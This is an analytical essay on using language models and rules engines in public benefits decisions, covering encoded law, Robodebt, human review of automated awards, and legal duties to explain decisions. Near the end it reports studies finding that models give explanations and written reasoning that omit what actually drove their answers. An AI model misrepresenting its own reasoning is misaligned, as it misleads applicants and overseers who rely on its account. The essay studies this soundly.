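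Han and colleagues' approach avoids much of this because the model finishes its work before the first claim arrives. The model writes the rules, people can inspect and test them, and the same program then calculates every award. For a public body, this seems a better use of a strong model than having it work out each claim afresh.

### A rules engine behind a conversation

Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026) describe the second design in detail in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*. In their Danish project, they call it Conversational Hybrid AI. The language model is a "bounded" interface that interprets what people write, while a rules engine controls which questions come next and what follows from the answers.

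The engine works from a Dynamic Condition Response graph, a diagram of the law that software can run. Each box names an activity, such as setting a deadline, and the role of the person who may do it. The boxes are linked by arrows that represent rules. A condition arrow means that one activity must happen before another can, and a response arrow means that once one activity has happened, another becomes obligatory. Anything the arrows don't forbid is allowed, so cases can follow different sequences. Danish public bodies already use such graphs in case-management systems.

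One example comes from a 21-page guideline on supplementary grants for students with disabilities. On page 14, it allows the agency to ask an applicant for more information by a deadline. If the applicant neither replies nor asks for more time, the agency decides on what it has, which often means a rejection. The graph for this part has five activities, and at first only one of them is possible, the case manager's request for medical information. The case then develops as follows:

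1. The request makes it possible for the case manager to set a deadline (a condition) and also obliges them to set one (a response).
2. When they enter a date, sending the information becomes an obligation for the applicant, and the software schedules the expiry of the deadline for that date.
3. If the applicant sends the information or asks for an extension in time, the expiry no longer applies. A request for an extension obliges the case manager to decide on the deadline again, though they may keep the same date.
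4. If the date passes first, the software records the expiry automatically. The applicant can then no longer send the information or ask for more time.

A student could easily miss this on page 14. A chatbot connected to the graph could warn them at step 2, while there is still time to reply.

The working prototype uses a different text, an 11-page Danish guideline for people who had been in close contact with someone infected with Covid-19. At each turn, the software gets the list of open questions from the engine and asks the user one, which the user can answer by choosing an option or replying freely. The model receives the reply and the permitted answers, and picks the answer that fits. When asked whether they lived with the infected person, one user wrote "No way, it is my neighbor", and the model returned "No". If a reply also seems to answer a later question, the user has to confirm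 that inferred answer before it counts. The software then checks that the value is of the right type, such as a date where the question requires one, and passes it to the engine, which updates the graph. Once no obligations remain, the engine produces the conclusion.

This shows that the parts can work together but, despite the word "accurate" in its title, the paper doesn't measure how often the result is right. The researchers plan to test the chatbot on artificial cases that caseworkers have reviewed. They also acknowledge that graphs become hard to follow beyond 20 or 30 activities, and many benefit laws would need far more.

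They also acknowledge the main risk, which is that a value can be of the right type but still wrong, as the 1,900 would be. The user has to confirm only the answers that the model infers for other questions. A direct answer goes straight to the engine, and the chat shows how the model interpreted it, with a button to change it.

### Checking the figures in a reply

Even if the engine calculates correctly, the model can misstate the result when it writes to the applicant. Cruz Degante (2026), in *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, tested a safeguard against this on the citizen-service website of Tlaxcala, a Mexican state. The chatbot there answers questions about 1,143 official procedures. Ordinary software extracts every amount of money from a generated answer and checks that it appears in the official record used for the answer. If any amount doesn't appear there, the citizen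 gets a standard text from the record instead.

When Cruz Degante planted wrong figures in 40 answers, the check caught all of them, and it raised no false alarms on 40 clean ones. In eight weeks of real use, the model wrote only 40 of the 380 replies, and fixed templates covered the rest. Two analysts who had not helped to build the system found no invented figures in those 40 replies. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of invented figures could be as high as 8.81%, at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 40 clean replies in a row (0.9119⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025). The check never had to intervene in those replies, so the evidence that it works comes from the planted errors.

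The same method would suit the supplement, because software could compare every number in a message with the engine's output. It would stop a chatbot from writing 340 when the engine had calculated 320, but it would let 320 through even if that figure was wrong, because it is in the record. According to Cruz Degante, the check also can't detect a genuine fee attached to the wrong item, a record for the wrong procedure, or a law that has changed since the office last updated its records.

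### Where encoded law goes wrong

People and models can both make mistakes when they translate a law into rules. Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen functions written by Opus 5.5 with a human-written reference program. They proved that 43 were equivalent and found cases in which the other seven gave different results. Six of these differences were the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the human programmers had given some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the official instructions specify $200,000.

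One bad rule can affect a large share of cases. GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 tax year got 91.4% of the boxes right but only 35.3% of the returns, mainly because it miscalculated the refund line, which made every return with a refund wrong. Ordinary testing may also miss rare situations. The sample returns that Han and colleagues used for repairs covered 93.3% of the boxes on the 2025 forms but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take. The final test returns covered 73% of the branches, so even a perfect score on them leaves more than a quarter untested, and those are likely to be the paths for people in unusual circumstances.

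Some legal terms can't be translated exactly into code. British benefit law, for example, treats two people as a couple if they are "living together as a married couple", which depends on many details of their lives. Lawyers call such terms open-textured. A rules engine can store a yes or no and apply the consequences, but someone has to make the judgement first. If programmers replace the term with a test the engine can calculate, such as a shared address, they change the law, because anyone with a lodger would then count as part of a couple. It is safer for the engine to stop and wait for an official to decide.

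Other failures come from cases that nobody foresaw. Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, counts the wages a person receives in each monthly assessment period. If payday falls near the end of the period, a weekend or bank holiday can put two months' wages in one period and none in the next. The software worked as its designers intended, but they had not allowed for this ordinary pattern of paydays. Four working mothers who lost money this way took the government to court. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational not to make an exception for them.

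### Robodebt

The best-known failure of this kind is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used conventional automation, not conversational AI. The government wanted to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often a year. The software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

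Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in half a year of work and truthfully reported no income for the other 13 fortnights, when they were on benefits. Averaging gives 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 a fortnight. The software would count 13,000 dollars as undeclared income and calculate a debt, although the person owed nothing. People could respond with payslips or bank records, but this was sometimes years later, and many no longer had them. If they didn't respond, the debt was based on the average. As with the Danish study grant, not responding counted against the person, but here the figure used in place of their answer had no legal basis.

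The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its report of July 2023. It found that the scheme had cost about 971 million Australian dollars and saved about 406 million, a net loss of about 565 million. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the legislation.

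Robodebt's results were highly repeatable, and the software could have scored perfectly on a test of whether it followed its specification, but the specification itself was unlawful. The supplement also averages income, but lawfully, because its own rule requires it, so checking the division would not distinguish the two. Finding the difference requires a lawyer to compare each rule with the statute, and test cases with irregular earnings for which someone has worked out the right answer by hand. A single test case of a person who worked for half the year would have exposed the fault in Robodebt.

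### Catching the wrong award

The error in the applicant's award has a different cause, because here the correct rule was applied to the wrong income. A model that calculates from the whole conversation might do better than the engine, because its input would include the words "usually 1,450". This is probably the best argument for involving a model in the calculation. An official who opens the payslips could also spot the error.

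If the office keeps the engine and records each month's pay in a separate field, the engine can block the calculation until all three fields are filled. This takes three condition arrows in a Dynamic Condition Response graph.

The office could also have a model calculate the award a second time and hold the claim for an official whenever the two results differ. This would be useful even if the model were sometimes wrong, as long as it didn't make the same mistakes as the engine. In the applicant's case, the model might get 440 where the engine got 320. But it would have to work from the original messages and payslips, because a model that starts from the recorded 1,900 will also get 320.

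## Making an official's approval a real decision

The fictional claim, with its calculated award of 320, now goes to an official for approval. An official who gets only the figure and an "Approve" button, without the payslips, will very probably click it. The office must therefore decide which cases go to an official, and what that official needs in order to reach a different result.

### Which cases need an official

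An office can place approval in four ways:

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official decides every case | Someone considers each person's circumstances | Slow and expensive, and attention drops over many similar files | Severe or irreversible effects, or wide discretion |
| Software grants, and only officials refuse | Quick payments, with staff time for the decisions most likely to hurt | Nobody sees a grant that is wrong or too small | Clear rules, where most people qualify in full |
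| Officials handle flagged cases | Staff time goes to the difficult files | Flags catch only the problems that someone foresaw | Many routine claims and a few complicated ones |
| Software decides, and people act on a challenge | Fast and cheap | The person affected has to notice the error | Small, fixed amounts that the office can easily correct |

The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how easily the office could correct it and how much discretion the case involves. If the law allows discretion, an official should exercise it, even if software does the rest. Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks, because the office can later pay the applicant the missing 120 a month but can't undo an eviction that the shortfall caused.

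The second arrangement would miss the error in the fictional case, because an award of 320 is a grant and would never reach an official. To prevent this, the office could treat a reduced award as a partial refusal. It could also have the engine calculate the award with each figure whenever an applicant has given two. In this case, an income of 1,450 would give 500 instead of 320, so the claim would go to an official.

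A flag like this doesn't help if the chatbot never recorded the words "usually 1,450". Officials should also decide a random sample of unflagged claims from scratch, so the office learns what its flags miss.

The fourth arrangement relies most on the applicant. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. For the supplement, a mix of the second and third arrangements seems best. Software could pay the full 600 when the payslips clearly support it, and officials could decide every lower award, every refusal and every claim with conflicting figures.

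### Two American programmes where refusals need a person

Two current American cases, one at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and one in Medicare, involve versions of the second arrangement, though neither centers on a chatbot that citizens talk to.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from military service. In 2020 it began to automate these claims with a system that extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. The system, which is not a language model, can grant claims that meet the rules and send the letters without human involvement. Staff handle the rest. The department's inspector general checked a sample of 160 out of about 8,100 grants from September 2023 to August 2024. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that the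 evidence supported most of the grants, but nearly all had at least one legal or procedural defect. Many letters, for example, left out the findings in the survivor's favour, which bind the department in later disputes.

About 5% of the grants (418) also led to a wrong payment. Because the sample contained only nine such errors, VA OIG prefers a cautious minimum estimate of 190 grants and $2.7 million. Some survivors got too little because the system left out an extra allowance for a caregiver. Like the award of 320, these grants were too small, and no official had looked at them.

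Recipients rarely complain about a grant, so the office has to look for such errors itself. In April 2020 an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Staff closed the report that month without changing anything, and the fault remained years later. VA's quality checklist for automated grants mainly covered whether the software had followed its rules and reached the right outcome, while the checklist for staff decisions also covered evidence and legal requirements. VA maintains that the automated decisions comply with the law, but it agreed to revise the checklist.

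Sending unfavourable decisions to staff doesn't guarantee that the decisions are right. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 benefit-reduction cases (34%). This rate isn't comparable with the 5% for automated grants, because the 34% includes errors of any kind and the 5% includes only wrong payments.

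Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, started a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. It covers more than a dozen procedures for which doctors now generally seek approval in advance. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that private companies use AI to assess the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), relies on this safeguard. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes the agency's assurance that licensed clinicians determine all recommendations for non-payment.

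The pay arrangements work against the safeguard, because each company earns a share of what Medicare saves on claims it doesn't pay. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Poor quality scores also reduce its pay, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF, the digital rights group that obtained the programme's records through a lawsuit. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. This doesn't prove the denials were wrong, since CMS chose procedures it considers prone to waste or fraud.

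*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces a further 800 pages that EFF published on 27 October. They include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Hanson reports that New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. The contractor accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Washington state, CMS asked about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". A blank letter suggests that nobody checked it before it was sent, regardless of who decided the request.

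In Texas, the approval rate rose from 62% at first to 84% after human review, according to a newspaper analysis cited in EFF's lawsuit and passed on by AASM, an American association for sleep medicine. If both percentages cover the same requests, people reversed 22 of every 38 initial non-approvals, or 58%. This would suggest that human review made a real difference, and that the first stage was too strict in most of these cases. But the account is third-hand and doesn't make clear when people stepped in. The Dispute Index lists the clinicians' time and their authority to overrule the software among EFF's concerns. CMS could respond by publishing how long clinicians spend on each denial and how often they change the result.

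### What the official needs

An official who could not have reached a different result hasn't decided anything. For the supplement, a real decision requires the following:

- The official can change the 320 or send the claim back without a supervisor's permission, and nobody marks them down for it.
- They know that the rule averages three months, and they know which mistakes the software tends to make.
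- They have time to read the file.
- The payslips and the applicant's messages are open beside the draft.
- The decision names a person who can explain the result and put it right.

Managers often promise the time without working it out. Suppose an official has to approve 40 files in a working day of 450 minutes, and each file contains a transcript that takes 25 minutes to read:

- Time available per file: 450 ÷ 40 = 11.25 minutes
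- Shortfall per file: 25 − 11.25 = 13.75 minutes

Even if the official spent the whole day reading transcripts, they would get through less than half of each one and have no time for the other documents. If those documents and the decision take five more minutes per file, each file needs 30 minutes and the official can finish 15 a day. Forty files would take 1,200 minutes, which is a day's work for about 2.7 officials.

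If the office can't hire more people, it could give full attention to fewer files. Eight full readings would take 240 minutes and leave 210 for the other 32 files, or about 6.6 minutes each. That is probably enough time to read a short chat and three payslips, but not an asylum interview. The office should then admit that officials don't fully consider the 32 files. This may affect whether those decisions legally count as solely automated.

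The budget also has to allow for disagreement, which takes longer than agreement. If approving a draft takes six minutes and correcting one takes 25, an official can approve about four drafts in the time it takes to correct one. A daily target that counts each as one file therefore rewards the official for approving.

VA's disability claims come closer to the first arrangement. VA official Robert Orifici told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. (This doesn't contradict the inspector general, because survivors' claims are for a separate benefit.) One of the main tools searches a veteran's file, which can run to thousands of pages, and compiles a summary sheet for the employee. In 2023 the inspector general found that the tool missed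 relevant information and identified false evidence, and VA has since improved it. Jason Anderson, who rated claims until May 2025, told The War Horse, a news site about military life, that the tool saved time but that he often had to find what it had missed.

It is less clear that staff have time for such checks. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and routinely punished staff for missing production standards. VA has also required up to 25 hours of overtime a month. Competence is another concern. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to the same hearing, Thomas (2026), the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, called a human in the loop "vital" and recalled earlier gaps in the training of claims processors. VA had carried out eight of the ten resulting recommendations.

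Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that VA told Congress errors have not increased with its use of AI, and that Democrats dispute this. The War Horse reported in May that staff decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, against a target of 98%, but only 84% of whole claims. The two figures are consistent, because a claim with three issues would be entirely correct about 83% of the time (0.94³). They don't settle whether errors have increased with AI, because VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, many of whom were still learning.

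VA's quality checks also reveal little about any one employee. Specialists review three to five random claims from each rater every month. A rater who gets 16% of claims wrong still has a 42% chance (0.84⁵) that all five reviewed claims are correct.

VA had also planned a tool that would propose a disability rating for staff to approve, but has paused it indefinitely. Staff would only have to agree with the proposed rating, whereas with a summary they still have to work out the rating themselves. The research on oversight is most discouraging about people approving a proposed answer.

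### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress the discretion of the person who decides, and seven require "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect.

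Part of the reason is automation bias. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. People can also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

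These findings may be too pessimistic for a benefits office, where an official can look up what an applicant earned. Many of the tools studied predict behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a judge has no way to look that up.

The best-known experiments in public administration are more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants decided about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and they followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did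 not do this, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made them more alert. However, people may trust an algorithm no more than an expert and still trust both too much.

All this work predates the widespread use of language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. These doctors had an average diagnostic score of about 73%, against 85% for those who got unaltered advice, although both groups had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. A newer model than the one tested would make fewer mistakes, but rarer mistakes are probably harder to catch. If 20% of drafts are faulty, an official who reviews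 40 files a day sees eight faulty drafts a day, while at 1% they see two a week.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them, and financial incentives had no consistent effect. This supports giving officials an easy way to stop a doubtful claim, such as a button that sends it to a colleague with more time. Neither study involved officials with real claims, so the size of the effect in a benefits office is unknown.

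The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines an American child-welfare hotline where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the tool show the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overruling the tool required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from outside the tool, such as the caller's account. An official who sees only the summary and the 320 has no such information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it.

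How citizens view decisions is separate from whether officials catch errors. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones. But Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2023), in *Did That AI Just Charge Me a Fine?*, found no general opposition to letting a machine use discretion. Participants used a self-service kiosk that appeared to decide by itself whether to impose or waive a fine, and judged it more favourably when it discussed the matter with them first. People may care as much about being able to explain themselves as about who decides. An office could exploit this, using a friendly chat and an official's signature to win people's trust without making its decisions more accurate.

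### Who takes the blame

Green's second criticism is that oversight can do harm even when the official tries hard. A rule that a person must approve each result makes a faulty system look safe enough to buy, and when something goes wrong, the supplier and the agency can blame the person who approved it. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An official with 11 minutes for a 25-minute transcript is in this position, because their name is on the decision even though someone else set the target.

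It can also become unclear who is responsible for a decision. Congress's audit office concluded that the document launching the Medicare pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for certain claims. But when Think Global Health asked the companies about the programme, those in Oklahoma and Texas referred it to CMS for the data, and the head of the Oklahoma company suggested that CMS had authority over denials. A patient would struggle to find out who could explain a refusal. Thomas warns that generative AI can make it even harder to identify who is accountable.

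Defenders of oversight can reply that the critics have mostly described bad working conditions. The hotline staff did catch errors, and a manager can change time pressure and accountability. On this view, the office should keep human approval but reduce the workload, put the evidence on the screen and let officials disagree freely.

Green doubts that better conditions would be enough, because many judges already had the power to overrule their tools and used it badly. Green would require an agency to justify using a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. This places responsibility with the institution, where it mostly belongs, but formal public approval for every small tool would be slow.

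Both positions depend on whether officials catch errors under real conditions. An office can test this before launch by giving a group of officials the normal number of files, with known mistakes in some, and counting how many mistakes they find. If they miss most of them even with enough time and the evidence in front of them, the critics are right about that system, and the office shouldn't rely on human approval to make it safe.

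### Signs of empty approval

The office has to keep checking how officials review drafts after launch, because workloads grow and people get used to a tool. A very low rate of changes is the easiest warning sign to measure, but interpreting it requires an estimate of how many drafts are wrong. Suppose specialists find faults in 10% of a random sample of drafts. An official who approved 500 drafts and changed two has let through about 48 faulty ones. If only 1% of drafts were faulty, the official would have missed about three. A high rate of changes doesn't prove good work either, as the judges' decisions show, so specialists should also check whether the changes were right.

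Very short viewing times are harder to explain away, because nobody can read a 50-page transcript in 40 seconds. The office should check the shortest times as well as the average, since a few long readings can raise the average and hide many quick approvals. Thirty approvals in the last half-hour of a shift would also be a warning sign.

The strongest evidence that an official's approval is not a real decision is that the official misses errors planted as a test. The office can take closed files, plant a mistake in each and mix them in with the day's work. Because the files are closed, no real applicant waits longer or gets a wrong award. Officials should know that such tests exist. Some of the mistakes should be facts left out of the summary.

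Even five test files can identify someone who isn't checking at all. An official who normally catches 80% of errors would miss all five only about three times in 10,000 (0.2⁵). But the same official would miss at least two about a quarter of the time, so the test can't reliably rank people who do check.

If most of a team misses the same planted error, the workload or the screen is a more likely cause than the individuals. The office should then give the team fewer files or show them the evidence more clearly, and re-examine the real decisions they approved under the old conditions.

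## Explaining the outcome and its reasons

Suppose the official misses the error and approves the award of 320. The applicant knows that they earned 1,450 in two of the three months, so they are well placed to notice what went wrong, if the letter gives them the chance. This one doesn't:

> We have assessed your claim for the supplement under the current rules. Based on your circumstances and the information you gave us, we have awarded you 320 a month. If you disagree, you can ask for a review.

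Nothing in this notice is false, but the applicant can only reply that 320 seems low. A useful notice needs a few more lines:

> We have awarded you 320 a month. The supplement is 600 minus 40% of your average monthly income above 1,200. The average covers the last three months. We recorded your income as 1,900 a month, based on your answer in our chat, so your supplement is 600 − 40% of (1,900 − 1,200) = 320. For every 100 by which your average income is lower, you get 40 more, up to a total of 600. A chatbot collected your answers, other software calculated the amount, and the official named below approved the award. If the 1,900 is wrong, you have until the date at the top of this letter to tell us.

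The applicant can put this beside three payslips and see that 1,900 was one month's pay, not the average.

### Four kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least four things, and an office that supplies one may believe it has supplied them all.

| Kind | For the supplement | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | A chatbot collects pay figures, a rules engine applies the formula and an official approves | Judging the service as a whole |
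| What caused this result | The chatbot stored the latest month's pay as regular income, and the engine used it | Finding the fault and other cases like it |
| The legal justification | Under the formula, a monthly income of 1,900 gives an award of 320 | Disputing the facts or the law |
| What would have changed the result | Each 100 less in average income adds 40 to the award | Seeing which facts matter, and how much |

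The causal account of the 320 is complete, but it doesn't justify the figure, because no rule tells the office to treat one month's pay as an average. The legal justification is sound in form but relies on a factual error. Even a correct statement of what would have changed the result can mislead if given alone. Someone told only that a lower income would mean a higher award may consider working fewer hours, when they only need to correct the record.

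### What the duty to give reasons requires

The duty to give reasons requires a public body to state its legal justification, including the facts it relied on, the law it applied, and how it applied that law to the facts. German law requires the essential factual and legal grounds, and French law requires the factual and legal considerations in writing. Danish law also requires the reasons to be truthful, cover the whole decision and refer to the person's own circumstances, although an authority may use standard phrases. Britain has no general duty to give reasons, but the statute governing a particular decision usually imposes one. The vague notice would be inadequate almost anywhere because it gives neither the income nor the rule.

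Some administrative lawyers conclude that decisions made with AI need no special standard of explanation. Danish municipalities, for example, compensate parents for lost earnings when they stay at home with a child who has a serious, chronic or long-term illness. A municipality that refuses because the illness isn't serious enough has to name the illness and the criteria, and explain why the illness doesn't meet them. Nobody expects it to describe what went on in the caseworker's brain, and on this view the parent doesn't need the mathematics inside a model either. The parent needs a justification they can challenge in court, from an authority that remains fully responsible for the decision however it was produced.

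This seems right about what belongs in the letter, but the causes still matter. If reasons have to be truthful, the letter must give the grounds that decided the case, and somebody has to be able to check that it does. An official can answer questions about their thinking, though imperfectly. Software can also repeat one fault in thousands of cases, so the office needs to know what caused the fault to find the other cases it affected. It makes sense to give the applicant the reasons and keep the decision trace for anyone who has to test them.

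The same lawyers have proposed a test in which a person and a program each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official picks the more convincing draft without knowing which one the program wrote. This would be a reasonable check on whether software writes as well as staff do. But language models are very good at writing convincingly, so an official who doesn't check the drafts against the payslips could easily prefer the one that gets the income wrong.

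### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result.

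The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but withheld the rest as a trade secret. The information it did supply suggested that CK's credit was very good, which did little to explain the refusal.

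An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, where an expert advised that to check the answer she needed the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The explanation has to be concise and make clear which data the organisation used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should be able to understand how the organisation used the data. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would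 have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had described to CK.

An organisation that claims material is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule against disclosing trade secrets, because the competing interests have to be weighed case by case.

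In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that the judgment gives people a right to an explanation but no right to an accurate one. The organisation writes the explanation and has an interest in making it reassuring. Outsiders can't check it without the technical detail, and companies can easily delay by sending trade secrets to overworked regulators. Metikoš would prefer that organisations making high-stakes decisions use models simple enough to explain reliably.

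The first criticism is slightly overstated, since the words "actually applied" and the order to explain the discrepancy both require accuracy. Metikoš's criticism about checking is more convincing. CK noticed the contradiction only because it was obvious, and a subtler one would probably have gone unnoticed. This criticism matters less for the supplement, because its formula is public law and short enough to print in a letter, but it would matter a great deal if a language model had worked out the award itself.

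But an applicant shouldn't have to rely on Article 15 to learn about the 1,900 figure. The right to an explanation under point (1)(h) covers only automated decisions, so it may not apply if an official really considered the claim. The applicant could get the figure in either case by using the ordinary right to a copy of their data, but an organisation normally has a month to reply. If the deadline for a challenge is also a month, the answer could arrive too late to help.

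### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act contains its own right to explanation, set out in *Article 86* (official text, AI Act Service Desk). It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, apart from systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and other laws may restrict it.

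Scholars disagree about how much Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the GDPR. In *Right to explanation*, Radtke considers the two laws' rights to an explanation nearly equal in scope, because almost every AI decision about a person involves personal data. Since *Dun & Bradstreet* already entitles people to an explanation of the result, Radtke expects Article 86 to matter mainly for what it reveals about the AI system's role. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws, concludes that Article 86 gives people complementary protection.

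For public decisions, the difference is probably larger than Radtke suggests. Article 86 doesn't include the word "solely", so it can also apply when an official makes a real decision with the help of a tool that recommends an award. It's less clear how much the official has to depend on the tool. The Act's preamble, quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, which is narrower than the article. Metikoš and Ausloos, in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, find that the new right leaves many legal questions open and look to court decisions on the GDPR for help.

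It is also doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article itself isn't among the parts of the Act that start late, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, but the delay of the high-risk rules to December 2027 also covers the rules that classify Annex III systems. Until then, it is hard to maintain that any of these systems is legally high-risk. A claimant could answer that Annex III already describes the systems, and that the amending law, on EUR-Lex, justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, neither of which an office needs in order to explain a decision. The argument about classification seems stronger, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before the delay ends.

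An office loses little by giving the explanation now. The longer notice covers the chatbot, the other software and the official in one sentence. If the official had also worked from an AI summary, the office should mention the summary in the notice and offer a copy.

### When a model explains a decision

The applicant might type "Why did I only get 320?" into the chat instead of studying the letter. A language model without access to the decision trace will usually answer anyway, by naming a common cause. A capable model might work backwards through the formula: (600 − 320) ÷ 0.4 = 700, so the income must be 1,900. It might then add that the applicant's wage has gone up.

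That explanation could be wrong even though it would sound well informed, because other facts could produce the same figure. Someone with an average income of 1,600 is entitled to 440, and if the office deducts 120 a month to recover an old debt, they also get 320. The model can't determine from the amount alone which explanation is true.

The problem remains if the model worked out the award. A model asked about its earlier answer reads the conversation and generates an explanation that fits. It has no dependable access to the computation that produced the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying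 the 1. The explanation was plausible, but it didn't describe how the model had done the sum.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than the faithful kind, so the detail in an explanation isn't evidence of its honesty.

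Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and counted how often a model justified contradictory answers. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same model can therefore score very differently on different tests of faithfulness.

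All these models are old by now, and none of the tests involved benefits decisions. Newer models may well give more faithful explanations. But the applicant can't tell from the text whether a given explanation is faithful, and usually the official can't either. If a model writes out its reasoning on a case, the office should keep that text in the file as evidence of what the model produced, but shouldn't send it to the applicant as the reasons for the decision.

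### Fixing the reasons before a model rewords them

A model can still be useful for explaining decisions if the explanation exists before the model sees it. The work then goes in this order:

1. The rules engine stores the decision trace.
2. The official adopts the facts and writes down anything the trace doesn't cover, such as why a one-off bonus should count.
3. The software locks the reasons and the trace, so that any later change creates a new version.
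4. The model rewords the locked reasons in plain language, or translates them.
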